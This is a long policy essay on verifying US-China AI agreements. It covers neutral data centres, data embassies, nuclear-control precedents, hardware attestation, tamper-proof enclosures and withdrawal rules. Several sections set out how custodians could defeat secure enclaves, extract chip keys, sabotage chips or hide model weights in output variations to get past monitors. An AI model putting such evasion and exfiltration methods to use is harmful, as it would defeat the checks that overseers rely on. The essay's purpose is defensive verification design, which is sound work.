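Governments already do something similar with software. Microsoft lets them examine its source code in tightly controlled rooms, and Huawei has given Britain access to sensitive information about its products. But source code is written for people to read, whereas a trained model is an enormous set of numbers, and an assessor probably would not find anything in it that the automated tools had missed. People would be more useful for judging short documents, such as a state's plan for using a model.

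### Moving training and everyday use to neutral ground

A site that only does checks could be fairly small. The more ambitious proposal would have states train and run their models in neutral data centres too. Harack and colleagues give four arguments for this:

- **Simpler checks.** The checking machines would be next to the machines doing the work, so models and records would never have to leave the building. This would give hackers fewer points to attack.
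- **More trust.** The Verifier would probably trust a neutral data centre more than one that the Prover runs, however hard the Prover tries to be open.
- **Lower cost.** A few large neutral sites could replace many national ones, leaving fewer buildings to monitor.
- **Commitment.** A state that left the agreement could lose the computing power it had placed abroad, so it would have a reason to stay.

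They imagine rivals moving their chips gradually and in step, so that each move reassures the other side before the next.

The argument about simpler checks is the strongest, because much of the small version's complexity comes from proving that the records at the neutral site match what happened elsewhere. The argument about cost is weaker, because it includes monitoring but leaves out the new buildings and power stations. States would also save little on inspections at home if they kept large data centres there, and they probably would. The United States and China seem very unlikely to run their militaries' models in a third country, where they would lose them at the start of a war. The larger version therefore seems realistic only for a limited share of civilian work, or for a joint project that both sides want to watch closely.

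### How much power would the host gain?

The host of a neutral site might start asking for favours. Harack and colleagues argue that, leaving aside the risk to the secrets themselves, hosting would provide little or no diplomatic or military power, because the host supplies trustworthy computing for checks and gets no control over anyone's AI. The parties could reduce any remaining concern by building several sites in different countries, so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown.

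How much leverage the host of a small site has depends almost entirely on whether there are backup sites. Suppose the agreement keeps each new model locked until it has passed a check, and only one building in the world can do the checking. Without seizing anything, the host could delay visas for the technicians and leave both rivals with finished models they couldn't use. The rivals couldn't quickly move the checking elsewhere, because both would have to inspect the new building first.

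Using several sites would solve most of this at a modest cost. If one site is lost, the others need enough capacity to do all the work. With three sites, each must be able to handle half the work, so the parties build 150% of the capacity they need. With five sites, they build 125%. That is affordable for machines that only do checks. But every extra site is another place where secrets could leak. If each site had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one such leak across five sites would be nearly 10%.

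The claim is much less convincing for the larger version. A country that hosted a substantial part of American and Chinese training capacity could raise the price of electricity, tax the sites or demand a share of the computing. Spare capacity on that scale would be very expensive, and spreading the chips over five countries would give each government a smaller version of the same leverage.

The rivals could also pressure the host. The United States could threaten to withhold replacement chips from a small host, and China could threaten the host's exports. A second site doesn't help much if its government is vulnerable to the same threat, so the parties would want hosts that depend on different countries.

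### Estonia's data embassy

States control their embassies in other countries, and Estonia has for several years had something close to an embassy for computers. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 led Estonians to ask how their government would keep running if an attack destroyed its servers, according to Euronews (2019). Estonia therefore put copies of essential data in a server room in Luxembourg. e-Estonia's *Data embassy* describes the site as fully under Estonian control and able to run the most critical services as well as store backups.

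The legal basis is the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, which the two prime ministers signed in June 2017. Its preamble acknowledges that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that protects embassies, was not sufficient for hosting data. The two states had to write their own rules:

- Luxembourg's officials, police and soldiers may not enter without approval from Estonia's representative, and its courts may not order a search or seizure.
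- The equipment belongs to Estonia and is immune from legal process.
- Luxembourg has to protect the premises as well as it protects its own.
- Estonia may use any encryption it likes, and its communications get the same priority as an embassy's after a major breakdown.
- Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's representative.

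Monaco reached a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021. The Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* explains that Monaco covers about two square kilometres, so a backup kept there would be exposed to the same disasters as the original.

These agreements show that a state will give up the right to enter a data centre on its own soil, and that another state will trust it enough to send important data there. But the parties are friendly. Estonia and Luxembourg both belong to the European Union and NATO, and Luxembourg has nothing to gain from reading Estonia's land register. A neutral data centre would have two owners who distrusted each other, and its contents might be very valuable to the host.

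The rule on emergency entry would also need to change. The Estonian agreement presumes approval to enter if there is a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action. The Vienna Convention has no such exception for embassies, although a separate treaty has one for consulates. The exception is sensible for an ordinary server room, but in a building full of tamper-evident hardware, a false fire alarm would let the host's agents reach the machines, and neither rival could be sure afterwards what they had done. The parties would probably want their own fire crew inside, with members from both sides.

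Disputes would also need a faster procedure. Under the agreement, Estonia and Luxembourg each have two months to name an arbitrator, and they must wait three months before either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make any missing appointments. A government waiting for a new model to pass its check would be unlikely to wait that long for a tribunal to form.

### The plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

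Governments once seriously considered giving control of a technology to an international custodian. In March 1946, consultants to the US State Department published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity itself, from the mines to the large reactors. Nations and companies could do the safe work under licence.

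The government committee that Dean Acheson chaired, which had appointed the consultants, agreed that inspection alone would not be enough and saw little hope in an agency with "merely police-like powers" trying to supervise national programmes. If the Authority alone could lawfully run a uranium plant, any other plant would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to guess what its owners intended.

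The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations to maintain a strategic balance, rather than place them on neutral ground. They thought a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. They relied instead on the fact that if one nation seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. For AI, this would mean putting comparable international data centres in the United States and China instead of one in Switzerland. This deals well with a host that turns hostile, but it does not protect secrets, because a state that seized its local site would have whatever was inside.

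Bernard Baruch, a financier, turned the report into the official American proposal and presented it in June 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list his main changes. He wanted to end the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly by atomic attack. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would keep their bombs until late in the process. A few days later, the Soviet Union countered with a proposal that states destroy all atomic weapons within three months and that the veto stay. In December, ten members of the United Nations' atomic commission supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

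Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw no reason to give it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet programme to attack. The order of the steps also favoured the United States, which could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then walked away.

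The Soviets did not believe the custodian would be neutral either. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American". China would have the same suspicion of an AI custodian that depended on American chips, cloud companies and engineers, wherever it was based.

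The report also relied on a technology that didn't exist: "denatured" nuclear fuel that would work in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. Scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and later experience proved them right. The neutral data centre has a similar weakness, since it needs hardware that can keep secrets from a determined state. But engineers can build a small one and attack it before any government has to depend on it.

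This is only one case, and the circumstances were different. In 1946 only one side had the bomb, so almost any sequence of steps would have favoured somebody. The United States and China both have large data centres and capable models, which should make it easier to find steps of equal value. But AI is already a major private industry, and an authority that tried to take it over would meet opposition that the Atomic Development Authority never faced.

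### Seals, cameras and borrowed equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is far more modest than the agency planned in 1946. It mostly leaves nuclear material with the states and companies that own it, and checks that none goes missing. It relies mainly on inspection, which the 1946 planners had considered hopeless on its own.

The agency needs a great deal of equipment to do this. The IAEA reports that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021 and that it supervised more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Cameras and radiation detectors record long jobs such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks, so inspectors don't have to be present throughout. Some of the data goes to the IAEA in real time, and inspectors review the rest on site. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, according to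 Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call these seals the most significant precedent for inspecting data-centre hardware in detail. An unbroken seal on a drum of uranium gives an inspector nearly all the information needed, because the uranium is not in use while it is sealed. A seal on a rack of chips can also show whether the rack has been opened, but the chips can train a forbidden model without anyone touching the seal. An AI custodian would therefore need monitors to find out what the chips were doing, and seals to protect those monitors.

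The IAEA sometimes uses equipment that belongs to the state or the plant's operator. According to IAEA slides, sharing equipment saves money, burdens the operator less, and can provide data the agency couldn't get with its own instruments, but the data may be hard to authenticate and outsiders may doubt that the agency's conclusions are independent. An AI custodian would have to choose between the operator's equipment and its own for almost every sensor, because data centres already measure their own power, temperature and network traffic. The operator's readings could be a useful second source, but a rival would be unlikely to accept them as the only one.

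The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which it has kept since 2019 at a plant in Kazakhstan for countries that can't buy fuel on the market. Kazakhstan is responsible for guarding it. This is an example of international ownership on a host's territory, but the great powers have little reason to fight over that uranium.

The agency also has an easier political task than an AI custodian would. Most of the states it inspects have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The IAEA has never had to inspect the most valuable military programmes of two rivals, which is roughly what a US-China agreement on advanced AI would require.

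### An international body for chips that stay at home

Most proposals for an AI custodian follow the model of the IAEA and would not change ownership. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The most complete proposal is the November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents as an example of how states could prohibit the development of superintelligence.

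*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would not move chips to neutral ground. Each state would keep them on its own territory, in sites that it declares to a new Coalition Technical Body. The rules cover any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025:

- Within 120 days, each state has to gather these chips into declared sites and submit a register of them, which it then updates at least every 90 days.
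- Inspectors must be able to reach the sites, perhaps within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If there are too many sites to monitor, the technical body can order a state to combine them.
- A state needs the body's approval to move chips and has to give 14 days' notice.
- A broken chip counts as a working one until the body has certified its destruction.

Private companies could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, and owners of small clusters might have to move their machines into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The limit of 16 chips is low enough that an unmonitored group would need about two years to reach the size of training run that the agreement bans. The limit is also hard to enforce. According to the draft, data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, those with 1,000 may or may not be,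 and those with fewer than 100 would be very difficult to find.

They see this concentration as the only currently feasible option, short of destroying the chips, because current hardware is not secure enough to monitor remotely. They estimate that better mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop, and more time to install. Custody in this plan therefore partly substitutes for enclosures that engineers have yet to build.

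The institution would have an international staff, but two rivals, the United States and China, would control it jointly. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that funds the technical body and appoints its director, and each could veto the body's decisions. The director could make urgent changes alone, such as lowering the limit on training, but they would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Medium-sized training runs would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. This joint control has the same potential for deadlock as shared keys. The arrangement does avoid Baruch's mistake of asking one side to reveal its assets first, since everyone's register would be due on the same day.

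The treatment of secrets is the weakest part of the proposal. Before a medium-sized run, the technical body's staff could examine all the training code and data under supervision, but could not take away any storage devices. The body could also demand copies of the model, including the finished version, and would share information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing. A third country, or a company with valuable methods, would have good reason to object. The staff could do these reviews in a neutral data centre without receiving the model, provided the machines there could keep the model secret from whoever controlled the building.

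## Whether keys can hold against whoever controls the building

Licences, joint keys and attestations all rely on hardware in a building. The people who run the building can open the cabinets, attach instruments to the machines and try again if an attempt fails. If they can defeat the cryptography this way, custody of the hardware matters more than who holds the keys.

Physical access threatens some keys more than others. The device identity key is inside the chip, so the custodian only needs to extract it. The private keys that sign licences and updates are kept elsewhere, and the chip holds only the matching public keys, which anyone may read. To escape a licence, a custodian therefore has to alter each chip so that it skips the licence check. Encrypted models and data are most exposed while in use, because the chip has to decrypt them first.

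A remote Verifier has only the signature as evidence, so an ordinary computer with a copy of a chip's identity key can pass as the genuine chip. If a developer sends its encrypted model to any machine that attests correctly, a thief needs only one stolen key to receive the whole model. The Verifier can cancel the key once it learns of the theft, but by then the thief already has the model.

### What the vendors exclude

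Vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the people who run the servers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a cloud company runs the chip, a processor vendor such as Intel secures it and the customer controls the data. An AI agreement would need almost the same arrangement, but with a rival government running the chip.

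But the protection is mainly against software attacks. Intel (2025) states that the memory encryption behind its confidential computing gives only limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access, and doesn't stop such an attacker from altering data or replaying old data. According to a RAND report quoted by Ansari, the security features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features to isolate cloud customers from one another on shared hardware. In 2025, academic teams with physical access to the machines cheaply defeated protections of this kind.

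Intel replied that such attacks were outside the limits it had published in 2021, and that it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. After researchers extended the work to newer server processors, Intel repeated this position in its announcement *TEE.fail* (late October 2025). A security veteran quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The article's reporter counted more than a dozen organisations that had given confusing, misleading or false assurances about such products.

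The exclusion makes commercial sense. A cloud company that tampered with its own servers would risk its business, and most customers probably worry more about hackers and other customers on the same machine. But in an agreement between rivals, the building's operator is the party most likely to attack.

### Proving who guards a machine

Intel advises customers to find out how well the operator protects its machines. During attestation, an operator can show that it holds the certificates of particular machines. The customer then knows that a signature came from a server in, for example, Microsoft's care, and not from one bought second-hand and taken to a laboratory. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports Meta's claim that extra protections would stop an attacker from impersonating its WhatsApp servers. Meta did not dispute that an attacker could still extract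 secrets from the AMD hardware.

Intel's answer depends on trusting whoever has custody of the machines, which the cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary. That works for a bank that trusts Microsoft to guard them. But if a rival gives a Verifier the same proof, the Verifier learns only that the machines are in the rival's building. The proof is more useful at a neutral site, where both sides could record each machine's certificate at installation and then watch the doors.

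Outsiders might also be able to check the physical protection remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes a single system that combines attestations from a data centre's separate parts with tamper-evident cameras that third parties could view and verifiable controls on who enters. A company could then prove continuously that it was meeting its security requirements. Much of the technology exists in separate pieces, but Aarne points out that governments can't mandate the system or include it in an agreement until someone sets precise standards.

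The Weight Custody Manifest, a new standard from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, would cover a small part of this by tying a model to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. Even with real chips, whoever approved a machine would need to know who was guarding it.

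### Why a buyer can't check a finished chip

Attestation also depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, who could keep a copy of the identity key or build in a hidden way to extract it. The buyer has no good way to find out.

To inspect an advanced chip fully, a laboratory strips it down layer by layer, photographs each layer, reconstructs the circuit and compares it with the original design. This destroys the chip and requires the designer's files, which are among the designer's most valuable secrets. The laboratory can measure the chip's behaviour first and compare other chips of the same type with those measurements, but a small enough change to a chip might not show up.

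X-ray scans may eventually help detect sabotaged chips. A study by Puschner and colleagues, quoted in the online discussion *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, suggests that they could image all of a chip's wiring in three dimensions without damaging the chip, but that the research is still at an early stage. Such an image would miss sabotage that changes only the trace impurities in the silicon and leaves the wiring the same.

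Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed defences against chip sabotage from design to manufacturing and found that none was sufficient alone. They recommend combining several, with the most thorough checks for the chips where sabotage would do the most harm. They also think neutral verifiers could help overcome the industry's secrecy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* adds, citing their survey, that nobody can patch this kind of sabotage once a chip is in service. The sabotage might be in a circuit block the designer bought from another company, or somebody might have swapped the silicon inside the package.

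A state that didn't make the chip can send inspectors to the factory, as the flexHEG designers suggest, or use simpler chips it can make at home. Cankaya takes the strictest view, that a state should never trust a processor made or assembled abroad, even after inspecting it. Hardly any state has advanced chips that would pass this test, and American chips made in Taiwan would fail.

Custody gives some protection to a state using foreign-designed chips. If China runs American chips in its own building, it controls every cable, so a hidden function in the chips can't easily send anything out or receive an order. But this doesn't help when China is the Verifier and the chips are in Virginia. Americans then control the building, the chip designer is also American, and China can rely only on a signature.

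### Designs that rivals could share

Aarne and Petrie consider several ways to build hardware that rivals could trust. The quickest would be to have international experts examine security chips already on the market, but Aarne and Petrie doubt these would be good enough. Manufacturers design them with less determined attackers in mind and hurry to release them before competitors do. Buyers also can't easily judge how secure the chips are.

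A published design would avoid some of these problems, and several already exist to build on, such as OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested early samples and production chips against advanced physical attacks, including precisely aimed lasers. Outsiders can do this kind of testing much more easily when they have the full design.

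Openness may still not satisfy a suspicious government. Some people have speculated that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that engineers from rival states design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. They think the enclosure is the part most likely to need a completely new design. Engineers can check a processor's logic mathematically, but the science of physical defences is less established.

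Aarne and Petrie suggest duplicate processors and nested enclosures, with one from each bloc. These protect well against a hidden flaw in either bloc's product, but less well against the custodian. Suppose the United States has custody of a device with an American and a Chinese processor. The American processor may already do what the US government wants, so the government only has to defeat the Chinese one. Nested enclosures have the same weakness, since the custodian presumably knows how to get through the layer that its own engineers made.

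In a simpler arrangement, each bloc would build the enclosures for the other's chips, with Chinese engineers making those for American data centres and American engineers making those for Chinese ones. Each side would have a strong reason to make enclosures that the other couldn't open. If a side built in a secret way to open them, it would have little use for it as long as its agents couldn't reach the chips.

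Guards at the data centre might be unable to stop a rival from exploiting a flaw in the guarantee processor's licence mechanism, because the processor accepts messages from outside. A flaw in a casing, by contrast, is useful mainly to someone who can touch it.

Cankaya avoids shared processors altogether and recommends an auditing environment that adds a third party's computers to the two sides' own, with parts from different suppliers so that a single flaw doesn't affect them all. Each side can also use a fast AI chip that it doesn't trust if a much simpler device supervises it. The simple device gives the chip a computation's inputs but not the answer the Prover recorded, then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match because it doesn't know the recorded answer.

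*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies a similar idea to traffic at the edge of a site. A device there replaces certain values in packet headers with random numbers so that nobody can hide messages in those values. If one side chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device uses the combined result.

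The design still has a large leak. Checkers can't yet reproduce every answer from an AI model exactly, and a Prover could use the small differences to hide tens of megabits of data per second in the output of a busy data centre. At 20 megabits per second, a secretly trained one-terabyte model would get out in less than five days. Although the design needs no trusted processor, it still depends on a trusted perimeter. It assumes that data has no other way out of the building, and it leaves the physical monitoring needed to ensure this as a separate problem.

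### Repairs, heat and guards

Any data centre has to let in electricity, coolant and technicians. Repairs probably give people their most frequent reason to handle the hardware. If a site has 100,000 chips and one in twenty needs attention each year, technicians make about 14 repairs a day. A machine removed from the building as broken may still work and contain part of a model.

One precaution is to make sure a machine is empty before it goes out. In a method that Cankaya describes, inspectors fill all its memory with random data, then ask for random pieces back within a time limit. If the machine returns the right data in time, it has no room left for anything else. This takes tens of minutes for a pod's fast memory and hours for its solid-state drives. Technicians may have to disconnect the machine first, because it could otherwise fetch the data from elsewhere. The engineering firm Amodo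 Design has begun early experiments with memory wiping.

Repairs also complicate key management. If a technician opens a tamper-responsive device, or a faulty sensor triggers its tamper response, the device wipes its identity key and can no longer attest. Someone must then give it a new key or throw away an expensive chip. But whoever can issue new identities can also issue false ones, so the two sides would probably want to issue them together in a shared workshop.

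A small sealed casing is awkward to cool. If coolant flows through the casing, each pipe needs a gap in the protective mesh, and fixing a leak requires opening the casing. Petrie and Aarne think the protections on other secure hardware could carry over to AI chips if engineers can adapt them to the chips' shape and heat. A sealed room has plenty of space for pipes, but people can walk around inside it.

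Cankaya would have the Verifier install sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, since a computer can transmit data without a cable. To protect the Prover's secrets, the sensors would send out only an alarm. The draft leaves open how to install the monitoring equipment securely and supply it with power. The power supply would be one more connection for both sides to inspect.

Much then depends on the guards and inspectors, who could be bribed or threatened. Cankaya suggests that the Prover could insist on inspection teams with members from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms in the chips and on-site inspectors. If doubts remained, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

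### How much protection is enough

No enclosure will stop everyone, so designers have to decide whom they want to stop. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, drew on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They call for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari argues that the standard should depend on the attacker:

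| Attacker | Likely methods | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence software | Cheating costs more than complying, which existing tools such as signed firmware can achieve in principle |
| Well-funded non-state groups | A limited number of physical attacks, using equipment that is on sale | Cheating costs more than complying, which requires hardware hardened against physical attack |
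| States | Specialist laboratories and sabotage of the supply chain | An attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later |

The middle row is a problem for off-switches scattered through a chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per switch is a tight budget once designers add defences against physical attack. A flexHEG can instead concentrate its defences in one casing.

For states, Ansari uses nuclear inspection as the model. A state laboratory could break into individual chips, but altering thousands of them one at a time would be implausibly expensive. Sabotage at the factory is more worrying because it could affect a whole production run. Inspectors might discover an attack by cutting open a sample of chips or finding a discrepancy in the device register.

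This standard is persuasive for a limit on computation, which a cheat could break only by altering many chips. It is much less persuasive for protecting secrets, because finding evidence of a theft a month later doesn't undo it. A neutral data centre that holds both sides' secrets therefore needs better protection than one that only has to show how much it computed.

The lower standard, making tampering evident, is achievable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, using methods that include cameras and seals. It warns that these chips also need some form of enforcement. By contrast, it lists tamper-proof enclosures among the main difficulties in building a flexHEG.

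### Prototypes and products by late 2026

The complete flexHEG still lacked a working prototype when Ansari reviewed it, but engineers have made more progress on the parts.

Speakers at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a tamper response for AI accelerators that destroys the chip. They reported that it effectively kept intruders away from sensitive components once a sensor detected tampering, and they described the method as ready for use. A manufacturer could install it before a chip leaves the factory. Their result covers only what happens after detection, so a skilled attacker might still get past the sensor.

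The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. A recruitment post by jonathan h says the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to the chips, but an advertisement for engineers is poor evidence that the company has achieved this.

Another approach avoids storing the main key. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure containing a physically unclonable function, a structure whose tiny random irregularities nobody can copy. The device measures these irregularities and calculates the key from them. Drilling through the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the right key. Researchers have designed covers that work this way without a battery, which would be useful for a device that spends months switched off in a warehouse.

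Better memory protection may also be practical. A talk announced by the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department presented Sorbet, an AI chip that has been manufactured. It protects its memory comprehensively while using modestly more energy and chip area. It would still need an enclosure to protect it from someone who attacked the chip directly.

In November 2026, AMD introduced a line of Versal chips with tamper protection inside the package, according to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026). A second piece of silicon, fitted with sensors, covers the whole back of the main one, and the device won't start if someone has tampered with this piece or removed it. AMD is aiming the chips at defence, critical infrastructure, financial technology and data-centre networking. The chips are also a plausible basis for network taps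 and other monitors, because customers can reconfigure the circuits after purchase. Protecting a large AI chip the same way would be harder, because its heat normally leaves through the back.

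## What happens when a party leaves, seizes the site or is attacked

Foreign guards and locks can make a data centre hard to enter, but the host state can always take the building by force. Harack and colleagues conclude that every verification scheme has to allow for a seizure, even if nobody expects one. Legal ownership may not determine who controls the site afterwards. The host state, the operator's home state and the users' state can all claim authority over the same site, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States. Whether a claim gives a state actual control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

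The four arrangements differ in what a state takes with it when it leaves and in what the others lose:

| Arrangement | What the leaver keeps | What the others lose |
|---|---|---|
| Owner control | Its buildings, chips and models, all working | The evidence and the inspections |
| Supplier control | The chips on its soil, which keep running if the supplier only tracks them, but stop when any required licence expires | The supplier loses a customer and its view of the chips |
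| Joint keys | Its buildings, data and chips, but the chips stop when the rivals' licences run out | The use of their own chips, if these needed the leaver's signature |
| Neutral site | Whatever it kept at home, including the originals of records it sent for checking | The means of checking, and any chips of their own at the site if it closes |

The row on supplier control assumes that the buyer leaves. If the supplier leaves, it keeps everything and its customers' licences run out.

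### Notice periods

Most arms control treaties let a state leave legally. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. Several allow a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and announced it again in 2003. Many states still don't accept that it has left.

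For a limit on AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. A state outside the agreement could acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members need to be free to respond by then.

Finke assumes that members can't switch off one another's chips. If they can, the exit clause also has to state who keeps signing licences during the notice period. Suppose a state gives notice in January that it will leave in April. If its rivals can stop its chips immediately, the right to leave is worth little. But if they have to keep signing until April, the state can use its chips fully for four months to prepare for a race.

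### Computing power as a hostage

Keeping chips on neutral ground gives a state a reason to stay in the agreement, because it can lose them if it leaves. If rivals move their chips there at the same pace, as Harack and colleagues suggest, neither side ever has much more at stake than the other.

Rival states with unequal stocks of chips would first have to agree on what counts as an equal step. Suppose one has a million chips and the other 200,000. If each sends 5%, the larger state sends 50,000 chips and the smaller one 10,000. If each sends 50,000, the smaller state has no chips left at home after four rounds, while the larger keeps 80% of its chips there.

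The effect of leaving also depends on who loses chips when the agreement ends. Suppose two equal rivals each keep half their chips abroad, and a state's chance of winning a race equals its share of their combined computing power. If only the leaver loses its chips abroad, its chance falls from a half to a third. If the site closes and both lose their chips there, its chance stays at a half. The leaver still loses expensive chips, but it is no worse off relative to its rival.

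AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes the hostage idea furthest. In this scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 under a deal called Plan A. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* summarises it, the United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada. Each side's chips need encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If either country detects that the other has broken the deal, it can destroy the other's data centres and stop sending the messages. The plan's name for this is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

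Mongolia borders China and Canada borders the United States, so each side's chips would be within easy reach of its rival's forces. That makes the threat to destroy them believable, but the hosts would have to accept that a quarrel between two other countries could lead to an attack on their territory. Destruction also adds little if the locks on the chips hold, because stopping the messages would be enough to disable them. It is mainly useful against a state that has learned to run its chips without the messages. The rivals could stop the messages first and attack only if someone began to move or alter the chips, which would leave time to correct a mistake.

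### The right to wipe or destroy a site

Harack and colleagues suggest giving each side the right to wipe or destroy a neutral data centre without the other's consent, to keep secrets from an attacker who breaks in.

The harm from a mistake would depend on what the site was used for. A site that only runs checks holds copies, so an accidental wipe would delay the checks, but the Prover would still have its records and the Verifier its tests. Destroying the machines would do more harm, because both sides would have to inspect the replacements. At a site that also trains and runs models, one wipe could erase months of both sides' work. Backups elsewhere would help, unless the wipe also erased the only copy of the key that decrypts them.

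Someone would probably trigger a wipe by accident eventually. If each of two parties had a 1% chance per year of doing so, a single site would have an 18% chance of at least one accidental wipe over ten years. For five sites, the chance would be 63%. A state could require two of its officials to confirm the order, but that would slow its response to an armed seizure.

A party could also abuse the right to wipe the machines. A Prover that expected to fail a check could wipe them before the result came out and blame a faulty sensor. The Verifier would still have the hashes, so the agreement could require the Prover to send the same records to another site within a few days and treat a refusal as a failed check. There is no similar remedy if a state that is falling behind erases its rival's half-trained model.

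A narrower right, to cut the power and erase only one's own decryption keys, might be enough for most purposes. It would let each side protect its secrets without destroying the other's stored files.

Somebody would still have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether a sensor had gone silent because of a malfunction or an attack. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how each side can destroy the other's computing power while losing its own, but includes no decision procedures.

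### When breaking an agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would gain by secretly breaking an agreement. It has two equal powers. If one catches the other cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and they race without restrictions. The model depends on three quantities:

- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race safely. The value of continuing to cooperate is 1, so a U(W) of 2 means that a state values victory twice as much as the agreement.
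- **P(doom)** is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI or a destructive war.
- **P(W|D)** is the probability that the state that cheats first wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0, so the expected value of cheating is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Cooperation holds if this is less than 1.

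In the main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Multiplying U(W) by 1 − P(doom) gives 1.35, so cooperation holds if a cheating state's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think a higher chance is unlikely if the hardware reveals cheating quickly, because the first mover's chance would then be close to a half.

The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, which is barely better than even odds:

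| Value of winning | Limit if P(doom) is 0.1 | Limit if P(doom) is 0.3 | Limit if P(doom) is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 | None: cheating never pays |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared only about keeping its present position would put it near 1, while one that valued each additional territory or resource as much as the last might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. Their 10% chance of catastrophe starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They chose a higher figure because the risk should be greater without coordination.

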